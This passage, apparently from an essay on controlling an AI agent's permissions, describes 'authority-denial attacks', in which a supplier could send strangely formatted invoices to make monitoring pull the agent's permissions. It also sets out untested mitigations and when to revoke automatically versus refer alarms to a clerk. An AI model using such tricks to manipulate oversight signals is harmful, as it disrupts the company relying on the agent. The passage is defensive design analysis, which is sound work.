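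An attacker could exploit this. Shajari describes "authority-denial attacks", in which someone creates evidence of apparent problems to keep an agent from working. A supplier in a dispute with the company could do this by sending many strangely formatted invoices. He suggests requiring corroboration for ambiguous evidence, restoring permissions more slowly than the system removes them so that they don't repeatedly switch on and off, and limiting each reduction in permissions to the affected tasks. He has not tested any of these measures against an attacker.

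The objection is much weaker for evidence that is rarely wrong. A changed model version or a failed integrity check is a definite event, so the company can safely remove the update permission automatically when one occurs. An alarm from a behavioural score with a precision of 0.06 should go to a clerk first, or at most hold the one operation it concerns.
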